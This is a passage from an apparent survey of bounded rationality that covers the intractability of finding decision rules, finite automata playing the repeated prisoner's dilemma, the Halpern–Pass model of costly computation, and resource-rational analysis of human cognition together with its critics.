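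An environment in their model is a list of situations, each with the cues that are present and the actions that would be satisfactory. A toolbox's score is the share of situations in which it chooses a satisfactory action. The problem is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches some minimum score.

They show that this problem is NP-hard for any fixed minimum above zero, so it almost certainly has no fast method that always works. It stays NP-hard even if the toolbox contains only one rule, or if a good enough toolbox is guaranteed to exist.

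It doesn't help either if the environment changes slowly. If there were a fast way to repair a toolbox after adding a single cue, action or situation, one could start with a tiny environment and build up any other piece by piece, repairing the toolbox at each step. This would solve the original problem quickly, so a fast repair method is just as unlikely to exist. A small change in the environment can require a complete reorganisation of the toolbox, and a process that makes only small improvements may get stuck.

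The proof uses environments with only two actions. If at least one action were satisfactory in every situation, always taking the more successful one would work at least half the time, so any minimum score up to one half would be easy to reach. The hard environments for these minimums must therefore include situations where neither action is satisfactory. This makes the result for low minimums less surprising, because a low score may be close to the best that any toolbox can achieve in such an environment.

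These results also bear on evolution. Some psychologists believe that people use their limited mental resources almost optimally, and say that evolution has already solved the hard problem of finding good ways to decide. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) reply that this only moves the difficulty to evolution, and prove that finding decision rules that work well enough with little enough computation is intractable there too. A perfectly rational agent is easy to specify if the computation it needs is ignored, because a short program can search through all the options. Such an agent would be easy to evolve but far too slow to use, like the chess program that searches every line of play to the end.

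Rich and colleagues argue that evolution would face the same limits even if it worked by chance instead of following an algorithm, since most computer scientists believe that these limits also apply to random search. Evolution might have been lucky, but they compare this explanation to saying that a coin is fair after it lands tails 100 times in a row. Because environments keep changing, evolution would also have to be lucky repeatedly.

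A better objection is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Rich and colleagues accept this, and their results leave open the possibility that real environments have structure that makes good programs easy to find. In the later paper they suggest that the world may be "friendly" in this way. They argue that anyone who relies on such structure should say what it is and prove that it helps. The sorter is a small example. Its designer can find the best program because the model excludes any interaction between the letter and the choice of procedure.

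This weakens the claim that brains run bounded-optimal programs because evolution must have found them, though it doesn't affect the definition of bounded optimality. It matters less to an engineer, who can settle for a good program and compare it with rivals. Das points out that it is more reasonable to expect a designer to solve a difficult optimisation problem once than to expect an agent to solve one every time it acts. A sorter that handles six letters a minute around the clock sorts over three million a year, so even a small improvement can justify a long search.

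Russell and Subramanian expected the best designs to be complicated and learning to play a large part in finding them. The toolbox results apply to learning as much as to evolution, so learning can't be relied on to find a good program in every environment. Russell and Subramanian's guarantee for learned programs assumes that each procedure comes from a class in which a nearly best one can be learned from a manageable number of examples.

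## Finite automata in the repeated prisoner's dilemma: limiting memory

The mail sorter's main limit was time. Game theorists have studied a limit on memory instead, mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players who can't keep count of the rounds may rationally cooperate, while players with unlimited memory never do.

### Why unlimited players defect

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. In the version in Rubinstein's 1998 book, a player's payoff is:

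| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Suppose the players know in advance that they will play ten rounds. A player might now cooperate for fear that the other will retaliate later. But nobody can retaliate after round 10, so both defect in that round. Nothing they do in round 9 can change this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

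Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium of this game leads to defection in every round. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only their own.) In experiments, however, people often cooperate to some extent.

### A strategy with two states

A strategy for the repeated game gives an action for every possible history of play. According to Neyman, the number of strategies for 100 rounds has more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world. He and others therefore consider only strategies that a small machine can carry out.

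The machine is a finite automaton with a finite set of states $M$, a starting state $q_1$, and two rules. The rule $f: M \to A$ gives the action to take in each state. The rule $g: M \times A' \to M$ gives the next state from the present state and the other player's latest action. $A$ is the machine's own set of actions, and $A'$ is the other player's. The size of the automaton is its number of states.

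Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, needs two states. The automaton starts in state C, where it cooperates. If the other player defects, it moves to state D, where it defects. It returns to state C when the other player cooperates.

An automaton's only memory of the game is its current state. The smallest automaton for a strategy has one state for each different way the strategy can continue after a history of play. Tit-for-tat needs only two states, because its next move depends only on the opponent's last move.

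### Counting to the last round

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each over ten rounds. The table shows how other strategies do against tit-for-tat:

| Rounds in which the player defects | Total payoff | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1 |
| Round 10 | 31 | 10 |
| Rounds 9 and 10 | 29 | 9 |
| All | 13 | 1 |

A player gains by defecting only if it waits until round 10. If it defects earlier, it gains one point and then loses at least two, because tit-for-tat defects in the next round.

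Waiting until round 10 takes ten states, one for each round. While the other player keeps cooperating, the automaton receives the same signal every round. If it returned to an earlier state, it would therefore repeat the same moves and never reach a new state.

In a game of $N$ rounds, two tit-for-tat players are thus in equilibrium if each may use at least two states but fewer than $N$. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, so the limit on states allows cooperation but does not guarantee it.

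### Cooperation between players who can count

A player with ten states would do better to defect in round 10, so the pair of tit-for-tat strategies is no longer an equilibrium. But Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that players may still cooperate when they have many more states than there are rounds.

His theorem allows mixed strategies, in which a player picks an automaton at random with chosen probabilities. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the largest numbers of states that the two players may use. For every positive whole number $k$ there is a number $N_0$ such that, if $N \geq N_0$ and

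$$N^{1/k} \leq \min(m_1,m_2) \leq \max(m_1,m_2) \leq N^k,$$

some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within $1/k$ of the cooperative payoff, which is 3 here. For example, if $k = 2$ and the game is long enough, two players with anywhere from $\sqrt N$ to $N^2$ states can average at least 2.5 points per round.

Rubinstein explains how such an equilibrium works. In a short opening phase, the players use their moves as a code to send each other random messages, and each must repeat the message it receives. Ten moves can encode 1,024 messages. If both players repeat the messages correctly, they cooperate for almost all of the remaining rounds, and otherwise they defect. Being ready for any message uses up the states a player would need to count rounds.

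He gives a simpler game with easy arithmetic. In each round, the players earn 3 each if both continue. If only one stops, the game ends, and that player gets 5 while the other gets nothing. If both stop, each gets 1. The players also exchange messages directly, and each must keep repeating the message it received.

Suppose there are 100 rounds and each player has 1,002 states, enough to respond to 1,000 possible messages. To stop cooperating in round 100 after a particular message, a player must reserve about 99 states for that message, because each of those states must also send the message back. The player gains 2 points in the one game in a thousand when this message arrives, but it can no longer answer about 99 other messages. One of those arrives in roughly a tenth of games, and the opponent then stops cooperating almost at once, so the player loses nearly 300 points.

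Papadimitriou and Yannakakis extended the theorem in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality* (1994). As Neyman reports their result, only the smaller of the two limits on size has to be low, and it may grow faster than any power of $N$, provided its growth is subexponential:

$$\frac{\log \min(m_1,m_2)}{N} \to 0$$

The smaller limit must also grow without bound as the game gets longer. It could be $2^{\sqrt N}$, for example, but not $2^{N/100}$, which grows exponentially. The result also covers other two-player games whose payoffs are rational numbers. Players can come close to any single outcome that gives each of them more than the opponent could hold them to by always playing the same action.

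In an $N$-round game, an automaton with $2^N - 1$ states can carry out any strategy, because it can have a separate state for every sequence of moves the other player might have made. With that many states (1,023 in the ten-round game), the limit no longer matters and backward induction applies again.

Neither theorem predicts that players will cooperate. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, as the game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs come to include the payoff from mutual defection and almost every other possible average payoff that gives each player at least what it can secure alone.

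The equilibrium is also fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that it works by "exhausting" the automaton with a complicated pattern of moves, and that this pattern would collapse if players sometimes misread each other's moves. Rubinstein doubts that limited memory explains why people cooperate. He thinks that even people with plenty of time and talent, playing only a few rounds, would not follow backward induction, because it isn't part of ordinary human reasoning.

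### Charging for each state

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) lets players use automata with any finite number of states in a game that repeats forever. Each player cares first about its average payoff and prefers fewer states only when average payoffs are equal.

Two tit-for-tat players are no longer in equilibrium. Since they always cooperate, neither enters state D, so either could save the fee by dropping that state. But a player with only state C can't retaliate, so the other would do better to defect in every round. Rubinstein compares the unused state to institutions and human abilities that decay when people don't use them regularly.

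He also requires that neither player ever want to switch to another automaton during the game. Permanent cooperation is then impossible. The players either always defect or settle into taking turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates.

In the simplest case of taking turns, each automaton has a "give" state, in which it cooperates, and a "take" state, in which it defects. One player starts by giving and the other by taking, so each averages (0 + 4)/2 = 2 points. A player that is due to receive stays in "take" until the other gives. This threat to keep defecting requires no additional state because the automaton already needs "take" to alternate.

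Cooperation becomes possible again if the players choose their automata once and for all, as in Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. Suppose each player uses a two-state automaton that defects in the first round and then cooperates, but returns to its first state if the other player defects. Both states are used, so neither player can drop one. If later payoffs count for nearly as much as present ones, neither gains by defecting after the first round. This fails in the 1986 model because each player would want to discard the first state after round 1.

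Players who prefer machines with fewer states also avoid counting rounds when they can watch each other instead. In his book, Rubinstein imagines two paratroopers, one of whom has to jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second doesn't need to count, because he can jump right after the first. For the same reason, a player in equilibrium never keeps repeating one action while the other player changes theirs, since the player repeating the action could watch for the change instead of counting rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players' actions therefore either match in every round or differ in every round.

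These results depend heavily on which kinds of complexity the players want to avoid. Rubinstein reports from work by Banks and Sundaram that if players also prefer fewer transitions between states, they can only defect in every round. By contrast, *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that when using more memory lowers a player's utility and players can use mixed automata, every feasible average payoff that gives each player at least what it can secure becomes possible again.

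*Finite Automata Play Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Information* reports a similar difference in a simulation. A population of automata mostly defected at first, then evolved to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when the researchers penalised larger automata, but not when they penalised automata for changing state often.

A penalty for each state can support cooperation even in a game with a last round. An automaton that never stops Rubinstein's stopping game needs only one state, whereas one that stops in round 101 needs 101 states and gains 2 points. If each state lowers a player's payoff by at least 0.02 points, the penalty for the extra 100 states cancels that gain. This works because stopping ends the game, so cooperative players need no state for retaliation.

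### One decision maker in a changing world

An automaton can also face an uncertain world instead of another player. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes an earlier model by Wilson in which an agent, such as a juror, receives a long series of signals about a fact that never changes and then makes one decision. An agent with unlimited memory would count the signals of each kind. If the number of states is fixed, the best automaton's states form a line from confidence in one answer to confidence in the other. It changes state only when it receives the strongest signal for either answer, and it rarely leaves either end of the line after reaching it.

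Suppose two jurors each have five states, from 0 (sure of innocence) to 4 (sure of guilt), and start in states 1 and 2. Early evidence of innocence moves them to 0 and 1, but later evidence points to guilt. The first juror is likely to stay at 0 while the second moves to 4, so they reach opposite verdicts after hearing the same evidence. Wilson suggests that limited memory may explain why people often give too much weight to first impressions.

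In Halpern and colleagues' model, the world is either good or bad in each round, and with a small probability $\pi$ it switches before the next round. The agent can play safe, which pays 0, or take a risk, which pays $x_G > 0$ in a good round and $x_B < 0$ in a bad one. It never sees these payoffs. Only after taking a risk does it get a signal, whose probability depends on the state of the world.

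Their automaton has states 0 to $n$ and follows these rules:

- In state 0, play safe. With probability $p_{\text{exp}}$, move to state 1 for the next round.
- In every other state, take the risk. After a signal that strongly suggests a good world, move up one state with probability $r_u$, unless already at $n$. After one that strongly suggests a bad world, move down one state with probability $r_d$.
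- Ignore all other signals.

Even an agent that always knew the state of the world could average at most $x_G/2$, since the world is good half the time. Halpern and colleagues prove that the automaton's average payoff approaches $x_G/2$ as $n$ grows, for a suitable choice of signals, $r_u$ and $r_d$. They assume that changes in the world become rare enough that $n\pi \to 0$ and $\pi/p_{\text{exp}} \to 0$. The agent then has time to move along the whole line of states between changes, and it soon notices when a bad world has become good.

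Besides these two conditions, exploration must become rare as $n$ grows. If $p_{\text{exp}}$ were always 1, the automaton would leave state 0 after a single round and take the risk at least half the time in a bad world. But exploration can't become rare too quickly, or an automaton that falls to state 0 after a run of misleading signals will stay there through most of a good period.

A few states are enough to do well. In one test the world changed with probability 0.001 per round, and a risk paid 1 or −1. The automaton moved up after a signal that had a probability of 0.4 in a good world and 0.1 in a bad one, and moved down after a signal with these probabilities reversed. The average payoffs were:

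| Agent | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always safe, or always taking the risk | 0 |
| Automaton with 2 states | More than 0.15 |
| Automaton with 5 states | More than 0.4 |
| Agent that always knows the state of the world | 0.5 |

With two states and $p_{\text{exp}} = 0.2$, the automaton takes the risk about two thirds of the time in a good world and one third of the time in a bad one, so its average payoff is about ½ × ⅔ − ½ × ⅓ = 1/6.

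### Comparing the automata with people

Halpern and colleagues argue that people behave similarly. Their evidence comes from contests organised by Erev, Ert and Roth, in which researchers competed to predict people's choices in an experiment. The participants chose repeatedly between a safe option with a fixed payoff and a risky one whose payoff depended on what other players did.

In the best model, by Chen and colleagues, a simulated person sometimes explores by switching options and otherwise repeats the last choice out of inertia. After a sufficiently surprising result, they instead take the option that did better in a small sample of past results.

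The automaton does something similar in each case. It explores from state 0, it stays where it is after most signals, and its position on the line sums up the last few informative ones. But this compares the automaton with a model of people's choices, so the resemblance doesn't show that the automaton would predict those choices as well as the winning model did. The contest also differed from the theorem's setting because the risky payoff depended on other players' choices.

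### Choosing a whole automaton

These models list a machine's states, but someone chooses the whole automaton in advance, as in bounded optimality. The agent doesn't make a new rational choice in each state, unlike in Lipman's model or a metalevel decision process. The limit on states corresponds to Russell and Subramanian's machine, and the automata correspond to the programs it can run.

The best program for a limited player can include a move that is not the best one available. One example is a player limited to nine states in a ten-round game against tit-for-tat. Defecting in the last round would earn 4 points instead of 3, but any nine-state automaton that defects then must also have defected earlier, which loses more points than the last defection gains. The best nine-state program therefore cooperates in the last round. When two automata play each other, each one's program is part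 of the other's environment, and in equilibrium each program is the best for its environment.

The number of states is an odd measure of memory. Counting to a million takes a million states but only 20 bits, because 20 bits can be set in more than a million ways. Even the eight-megabyte chess computer has far more possible memory contents than it would need to count the rounds of any game. A limit on states seems more natural for people, which Rubinstein illustrates by asking whether his readers have ever been told to turn right at the seventeenth intersection.

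Some simple strategies need unlimited memory. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* gives the example of defecting exactly when the other player has defected more often than cooperated. In an endless game, no finite automaton can play this strategy, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

The number of states also doesn't measure running time. An automaton makes one move per round, however long a real machine would take to compute its next state. Two automata of the same size count as equally simple even if one follows a much more complicated rule for changing state. Rubinstein himself calls the number of states a very naive measure of complexity.

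All these models leave out the work of choosing the automaton. Rubinstein states in 1986 that he ignores the computation needed to find the best rules. In his book he concedes that the players' problem may be harder than in the ordinary repeated game, because they must weigh their payoffs against the number of states. He doesn't find this strange, since people often think hard about what instructions to give to someone with limited abilities, or to their own later selves. But even experts can find the choice difficult. Halpern and colleagues could not determine the best automaton of a given size for their model of a changing world, and proved only that their simple automata come close to the highest possible payoff when they have enough states.

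## Paying for running time: costly computation in games and in human thought

An automaton makes its move at once, however hard the move is to work out. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass proposed a model in which the agent chooses a more general machine, and the agent's utility depends on both the outcome and how much work the machine does.

The machine is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite list of states and an unlimited tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. At each step it reads one square. Its state and the symbol determine what it writes there, which way it moves, which state it enters and whether it stops. Any ordinary computer program has an equivalent Turing machine. Because the tape is unlimited, a Turing machine can keep a count of any size, which a finite automaton can't.

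### When declining to answer is best

Halpern and colleagues describe an agent who is asked whether a number is prime. The agent earns \$1,000 for a right answer, loses \$1,000 for a wrong one, and earns \$1 for passing.

With these payoffs, an agent that can't calculate should still answer if it thinks it has more than a 50.05% chance of being right. The suggested numbers are below $2^{40}$, and only about 3.7% of the numbers in that range are prime. If each number were equally likely, an agent that always answered "not prime" would average about \$925. Passing is attractive only if the questioner chooses hard cases, for example by making half the numbers prime and the other half products of two large primes.

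In the formal model, $t$ is what the agent knows at the start, here the number itself, and $s$ is a state that covers everything it is uncertain about. Machine $M$ produces the output $O(M,s,t)$ and has complexity $C(M,s,t)$. The complexity can be the machine's running time, the memory it uses, its number of states, or even how difficult it is to think of. The agent chooses the machine with the highest expected utility:

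$$EU(M) = \sum_{s,t} \Pr(s,t)\; u\big(s,\,t,\,O(M,s,t),\,C(M,s,t)\big)$$

Halpern and colleagues use smaller payoffs in the formal version of the example. A right answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, minus the complexity in both cases. The complexity is 0 if the machine finishes within $2^{20}$ steps (about a million) and 10 if it takes longer. A late right answer is therefore worth 0, less than passing within the limit.

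Suppose that half the numbers are prime, that a wrong answer is worth −10 minus the complexity, and that the agent knows a reliable test but is unsure how long it will take. The table compares four machines for two different beliefs about the test:

| Machine | Test has a 2/3 chance of finishing in time | Test has a 1/20 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | 1 | 1 |
| Guess | 0 | 0 |
| Run the test to the end | 6.67 | 0.5 |
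| Run the test, but pass just before the deadline | 7 | 1.45 |

The last machine is the best in both columns because the first million steps are free. If starting the test cost 0.6, its values would fall to 6.4 and 0.85, and an agent with the second belief should pass without running the test.

The model faces a difficulty like the one in King's puzzle. For any particular number, the best machine is a trivial one that always prints "prime" or always prints "not prime". Halpern and colleagues offer two solutions. In the first, the agent chooses its machine before it sees the number, as in bounded optimality. The second includes impossible worlds, which allow the agent to be mistaken about its own machines, for example about how soon one will stop. The designer of a bounded-optimal program, by contrast, uses the machine's true running times. Like Lipman's model, this one takes the agent's beliefs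 as given.

### Half the combination to a safe

A charge for computation also changes the value of information. In another of their examples, a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Learning the number is worth \$1,000,000. Someone offers to reveal the first 20 digits of the combination.

In the usual calculation this offer is worth nothing, because the agent still gives each possible secret a probability of one in a thousand. But at one attempt per second, trying all $2^{40}$ combinations would take about 35,000 years, and trying the remaining $2^{20}$ about 12 days. If the agent's utility depends on running time, the digits are valuable because they let it use a much faster machine. The same reasoning explains why companies pay for better algorithms, although an algorithm provides no new facts about the world.

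### Rock-paper-scissors with a fee for randomising

The model can also describe games in which each player chooses a machine. An ordinary game with finitely many moves always has an equilibrium if players may randomise. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move a third of the time, and neither can do better by changing.

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and 0.01 is deducted from a player's payoff for using a machine that randomises instead of one that always makes the same move. Against any given opponent, a player who randomises gets an average of the payoffs from the individual moves, minus the deduction. At least one of those moves must do as well as the average, and always making that move avoids the deduction. Each player's best reply is therefore always a fixed move.

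But two players with fixed moves can't be in equilibrium either, because at least one of them isn't winning and could win by switching to the move that beats the opponent's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, however small the fee. If randomising carries no extra fee, the usual equilibrium returns.

The result matters more for the theory than for actual players. With a fee of 0.01, two players who choose each move with equal probability could each gain only 0.01 by switching strategy, so a slightly looser definition of equilibrium would still count their strategies as an equilibrium.

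### Stopping early and disagreeing for good

Halpern and colleagues use their model to explain why people give too much weight to the first evidence they hear. An agent must guess a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can read a series of signals, each correct with the same probability, but reading each one reduces its utility. After enough signals, the expected benefit of reading another no longer makes up for that loss.

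Suppose each signal is correct with probability 0.7 and costs 0.02, and a correct guess is worth 1. The agent should stop when one answer is far enough ahead:

| Stop when one answer leads by | Probability of guessing correctly | Average number of signals | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.0 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 3.4 | 0.776 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 6.4 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 9.3 | 0.780 |

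The best rule is to stop once one value leads by three signals. If the first three signals favour 0 and the next ten favour 1, the agent guesses 0 with 93% confidence and never reads the rest. Someone who had read all 13 would be more than 99% sure that the bit is 1.

Two agents with this rule can also reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose Anna has already heard one signal that a defendant is innocent, and Ben has heard one that he is guilty. Both then attend a trial that presents two signals of innocence and then four of guilt. After the first two, Anna has a lead of three for innocence and stops listening. Ben has a lead of only one for innocence, so he listens to the other four and ends with a lead of three for guilt. Wilson's jurors, who were finite automata, disagreed in the same way, but because their memory was limited.

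The explanation fits people who stop looking at new evidence once they feel sure. An agent in this model gives full weight to every signal it reads, so the explanation doesn't cover people who take in later evidence but give it too little weight.

### Choosing a program for a mind

Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to people, treating the human mind as the machine. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, use a definition close to Russell and Subramanian's to predict that people will behave like the best program their minds can run. Lewis and colleagues also distinguish the environments a person has adapted to from the one in which a researcher observes them. Behaviour can look poor because the mind is limited, because the laboratory differs from everyday life, or both. For example, the longer ago people last used a piece of information, the less likely they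 are to need it, so forgetting it gradually may be efficient in everyday life even though it lowers scores on memory tests. To attribute a mistake to a mental limit, a theorist should show that a theory without the limit fails to predict it. Like bounded optimality, this approach counts the computation needed to run the best program but not to find it.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use two formulas. One defines the best mind over a whole lifetime. Let $M_B$ be the set of minds that a brain $B$ could have, $E$ the person's environment, and $l_t$ everything the person has experienced up to time $t$. The best mind is the one whose actions $A_t = m(l_t)$ lead to the highest expected utility over the whole life history $l_T$:

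$$m^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{m \in M_B}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(l_T) \mid E,\; A_t = m(l_t)\big]$$

The other formula defines the best heuristic $h$, or method of thinking, for a single decision:

$$h^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{h \in H_B}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)\big]\Big)$$

Here $t_h$ is the time the heuristic takes, $\rho$ is the amount of mental resources it occupies, and $\lambda$ is the value of those resources in their best alternative use. The lifetime formula needs no separate cost, because time spent thinking already leaves less time for the rest of life. The cost in the formula for one decision stands for everything the person gives up later.

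Suppose someone has an hour to answer quiz questions. A quick method takes one minute per question and earns 6 points on average, and a careful method takes three minutes and earns 10. If there are more questions than anyone could answer, the quick method earns 360 points in the hour and the careful one 200. Each minute is then worth 6 points, so after subtracting the value of the time used, the quick method is worth 6 − 6 = 0 per question and the careful one 10 − 18 = −8. With only 15 questions, the careful method earns 150 points in 45 minutes and the quick one only 90 in 15. Both leave time unused, so an extra minute is worth nothing. The formula for one decision favours the better method in both cases, but only if someone has first worked out the value of a minute.

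Lieder and Griffiths think that people have mostly acquired good, though imperfect, heuristics through evolution, learning and childhood development. They don't claim that people solve these formulas. To allow for imperfect adaptation, they also define a heuristic that performs best on average across all environments consistent with what the person and their ancestors have experienced.

### Estimates that stay too close to the first guess

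When people estimate an unknown number, their answer is often too close to the number they started from, which psychologists call an anchor. The usual explanation is that people adjust from the anchor and stop too soon. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model in which people stop at the right point, given the time that further thought would take.

In their model, the person repeatedly proposes a change to the current estimate and accepts or rejects it at random, with probabilities that favour better estimates. If this continued long enough, the answers would match those of ideal probabilistic reasoning. But each step takes time, and the early steps usually help most.

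A simplified version shows how the best stopping point depends on the costs. Suppose the anchor is 40 too high, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and the person loses one point for each unit of error and three for each adjustment. The losses are:

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total loss | Total loss if an adjustment costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
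| 2 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 23 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 26.5 |

The best plan is to make three adjustments and accept an error of 5. When time matters more, the person should stop after two and accept an error of 10. Since people don't know in advance how far the anchor is from the right answer, they can't choose a separate number of adjustments for each anchor. Someone who always makes three will be wrong by 10 if the anchor is 80 too high.

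The model therefore predicts a larger bias when people are in a hurry or start from a more distant anchor, and a smaller one when accuracy matters more. Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring effects fit this account. A fixed habit of making three adjustments would also produce a larger bias for distant anchors, so changing the value of time or accuracy tests the model better than changing the anchor.

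### One imagined trial

A similar argument may explain probability matching. If one of two buttons gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, many people press the better button about 70% of the time. They win 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, although they would win 70% by always pressing it.

Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Vul and colleagues on an agent that imagines the result of a choice a few times and then picks the option that won most often. An agent that imagines just one result will match probabilities. Suppose that imagining a result takes one second and pressing a button takes ten. On each trial exactly one of the two buttons gives a reward, and the left button's chance of being that one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent's results are:

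| Results imagined | Chance of a reward | Seconds per choice | Rewards per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 13 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 15 | 2.9 |

Imagining one result is best, because more thinking delays the next choice and improves this one only slightly. In experiments, people chose the better button more often when the payments were larger, which Lieder and Griffiths take as support. But doubling every payment in the table would double every value in the last column, so imagining one result would still be best. Larger payments justify more thought only if they rise relative to the value of whatever else the person could do with the time.

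The most convincing evidence comes from a strategy that a computer found before psychologists had described it. In the task, people choose among several bets whose payoffs are hidden until they click on them. Each bet's payoff depends on the colour of a ball, and people know how likely each colour is. When the stakes are low and one colour is much more likely than the others, the best strategy is to look only at the payoffs for that colour, one bet at a time, and take the first bet that pays enough. Lieder and colleagues then found in an experiment that people use this strategy specifically in the kinds of problems where it is best.

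Other results are less favourable. In planning tasks like those described earlier, people scored about 86% of the maximum for balancing decision quality against time, but their behaviour matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they collect more evidence than they need to maximise their earnings.

### A price for each operation or a fixed budget

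A theorist can limit computation by subtracting a penalty for each operation, as in the formula for a single decision, or by fixing the amount of time or memory and comparing all the programs that fit, as in bounded optimality. In game theory, Rubinstein takes the first approach by penalizing automata for their states, and Neyman takes the second by capping the number of states.

If a program is the best at some price, no program that uses the same resources or fewer can do better, because that program would also have been better at that price. But a program can be the best within a budget without being the best at any price. Suppose guessing takes no time and is worth 0, a rough estimate takes 5 seconds and is worth 4, and a full calculation takes 10 seconds and is worth 10. With a limit of 7 seconds, the estimate is best. If each second has a price instead, the estimate beats guessing only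 when the price is below 0.8 and beats the full calculation only when it is above 1.2, so no price makes the estimate best.

Assigning a cost to computation makes the analysis easier because the theorist can study one decision at a time. It also explains why people think harder about important decisions. Lieder and Griffiths cite a study by van den Berg and Ma of how people's performance changes as they have more to remember. A model in which people choose how much memory to use by weighing its benefits against its costs fitted the results better than one with a fixed amount. The main weakness of this approach is that the theorist has to express mental work and its results in the same units, but nobody can directly observe how many points or dollars a second of thought is worth.

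A fixed budget avoids this problem, since one can state it in seconds or bits. It also accounts for competition between uses of the same memory, as in the small version of King's puzzle, where storing one answer meant deleting another. But if the budget applies to a single decision, the agent has no reason to leave any of it unused, even on a trivial question. If it covers a whole lifetime, the theorist has to compare entire minds, which is far too difficult.

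In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Julia Haas and Colin Klein argue that studying one mental process at a time misses this competition. Most people can remember a three-digit number or do simple mental arithmetic, but doing both together is hard. Analysing either task alone would not predict this difficulty. A penalty per operation could account for it only if the penalty for using memory for arithmetic rose whenever another task needed the same memory.

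### Can a suitable cost excuse any behaviour?

Any behaviour is optimal for some choice of costs. If a person uses a bad method, a theorist can assume that every better method has too high a computational cost. According to Icard, judgements of resource rationality depend on what counts as a good outcome and on the limits of the agent's abilities. A judgement based on made-up limits may be mathematically correct, but it doesn't explain the person's behaviour.

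Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's paper make this criticism. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that, taken to its extreme, the claim that people are optimal given their limits is meaningless, because the brain's structure limits everything it does. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that researchers assume different limits for each subject, such as limited time when they study decisions and a limited number of variables when they study reasoning. They propose always using the same limit on how much information the mind can carry from one stage to the next. This would leave theorists less freedom, though the three admit it isn't always obvious how to apply the limit.

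Lieder and Griffiths accept that researchers can misuse their method, particularly because it encourages them to revise the assumed limits when a prediction fails. They recommend measuring the limits separately, for example with tests of memory or processing speed. If researchers have to estimate a limit from the behaviour they want to explain, they should test the finished model on something else. Lewis and colleagues make the related point that the theorist chooses the program by its utility, not by how well it fits the data.

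In one experiment, participants heard a tone and saw a pattern, and had to respond to the tone aloud before pressing a button for the pattern. They earned more for fast responses but lost points if they responded in the wrong order. Suppose they lose one point for each 10 milliseconds between the two responses and 100 points for the wrong order, and that the actual gap varies around the intended one in a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 50 milliseconds, the best gap to aim for is about 102 milliseconds. If it is 100, the best gap is about 166. A researcher who measures how much a person's timing varies in a separate task can therefore predict the gap in this one and test that prediction.

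Such tests are still uncommon. Cvetomir Dimov observes that many successful applications hardly depend on mental abilities. He attributes this to the difficulty of measuring one ability in isolation, since even a simple task uses several. Lieder and Griffiths agree that uncertainty about these abilities makes their models hard to refute in practice. Lewis and Howes add that penalizing mental effort, rather than time, gives theorists even more freedom unless they also have a theory of how unpleasant effort is.

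Even a correctly measured limit may not be a limit of the brain. Davis and Marcus point out that people can greatly improve their memory with tricks such as imagining the items they want to remember along a familiar route. The same brain can evidently run a better program, so ordinary memory is optimal only if the effort of learning and using the trick outweighs its benefits. They also mention parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord, a mistake that saving effort could not justify. Lieder and Griffiths can reply that evolution and learning don't prepare people well for rare situations, but they would then be conceding that the best program doesn't always explain what people do.

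Some limits may result from a good compromise. Lieder and Griffiths discuss research suggesting that people struggle to do two things at once because different tasks use the same representations in the brain. Sharing representations makes new tasks quicker to learn but causes interference when two tasks need them at the same time. This explanation assumes another limit, on the time available for learning.

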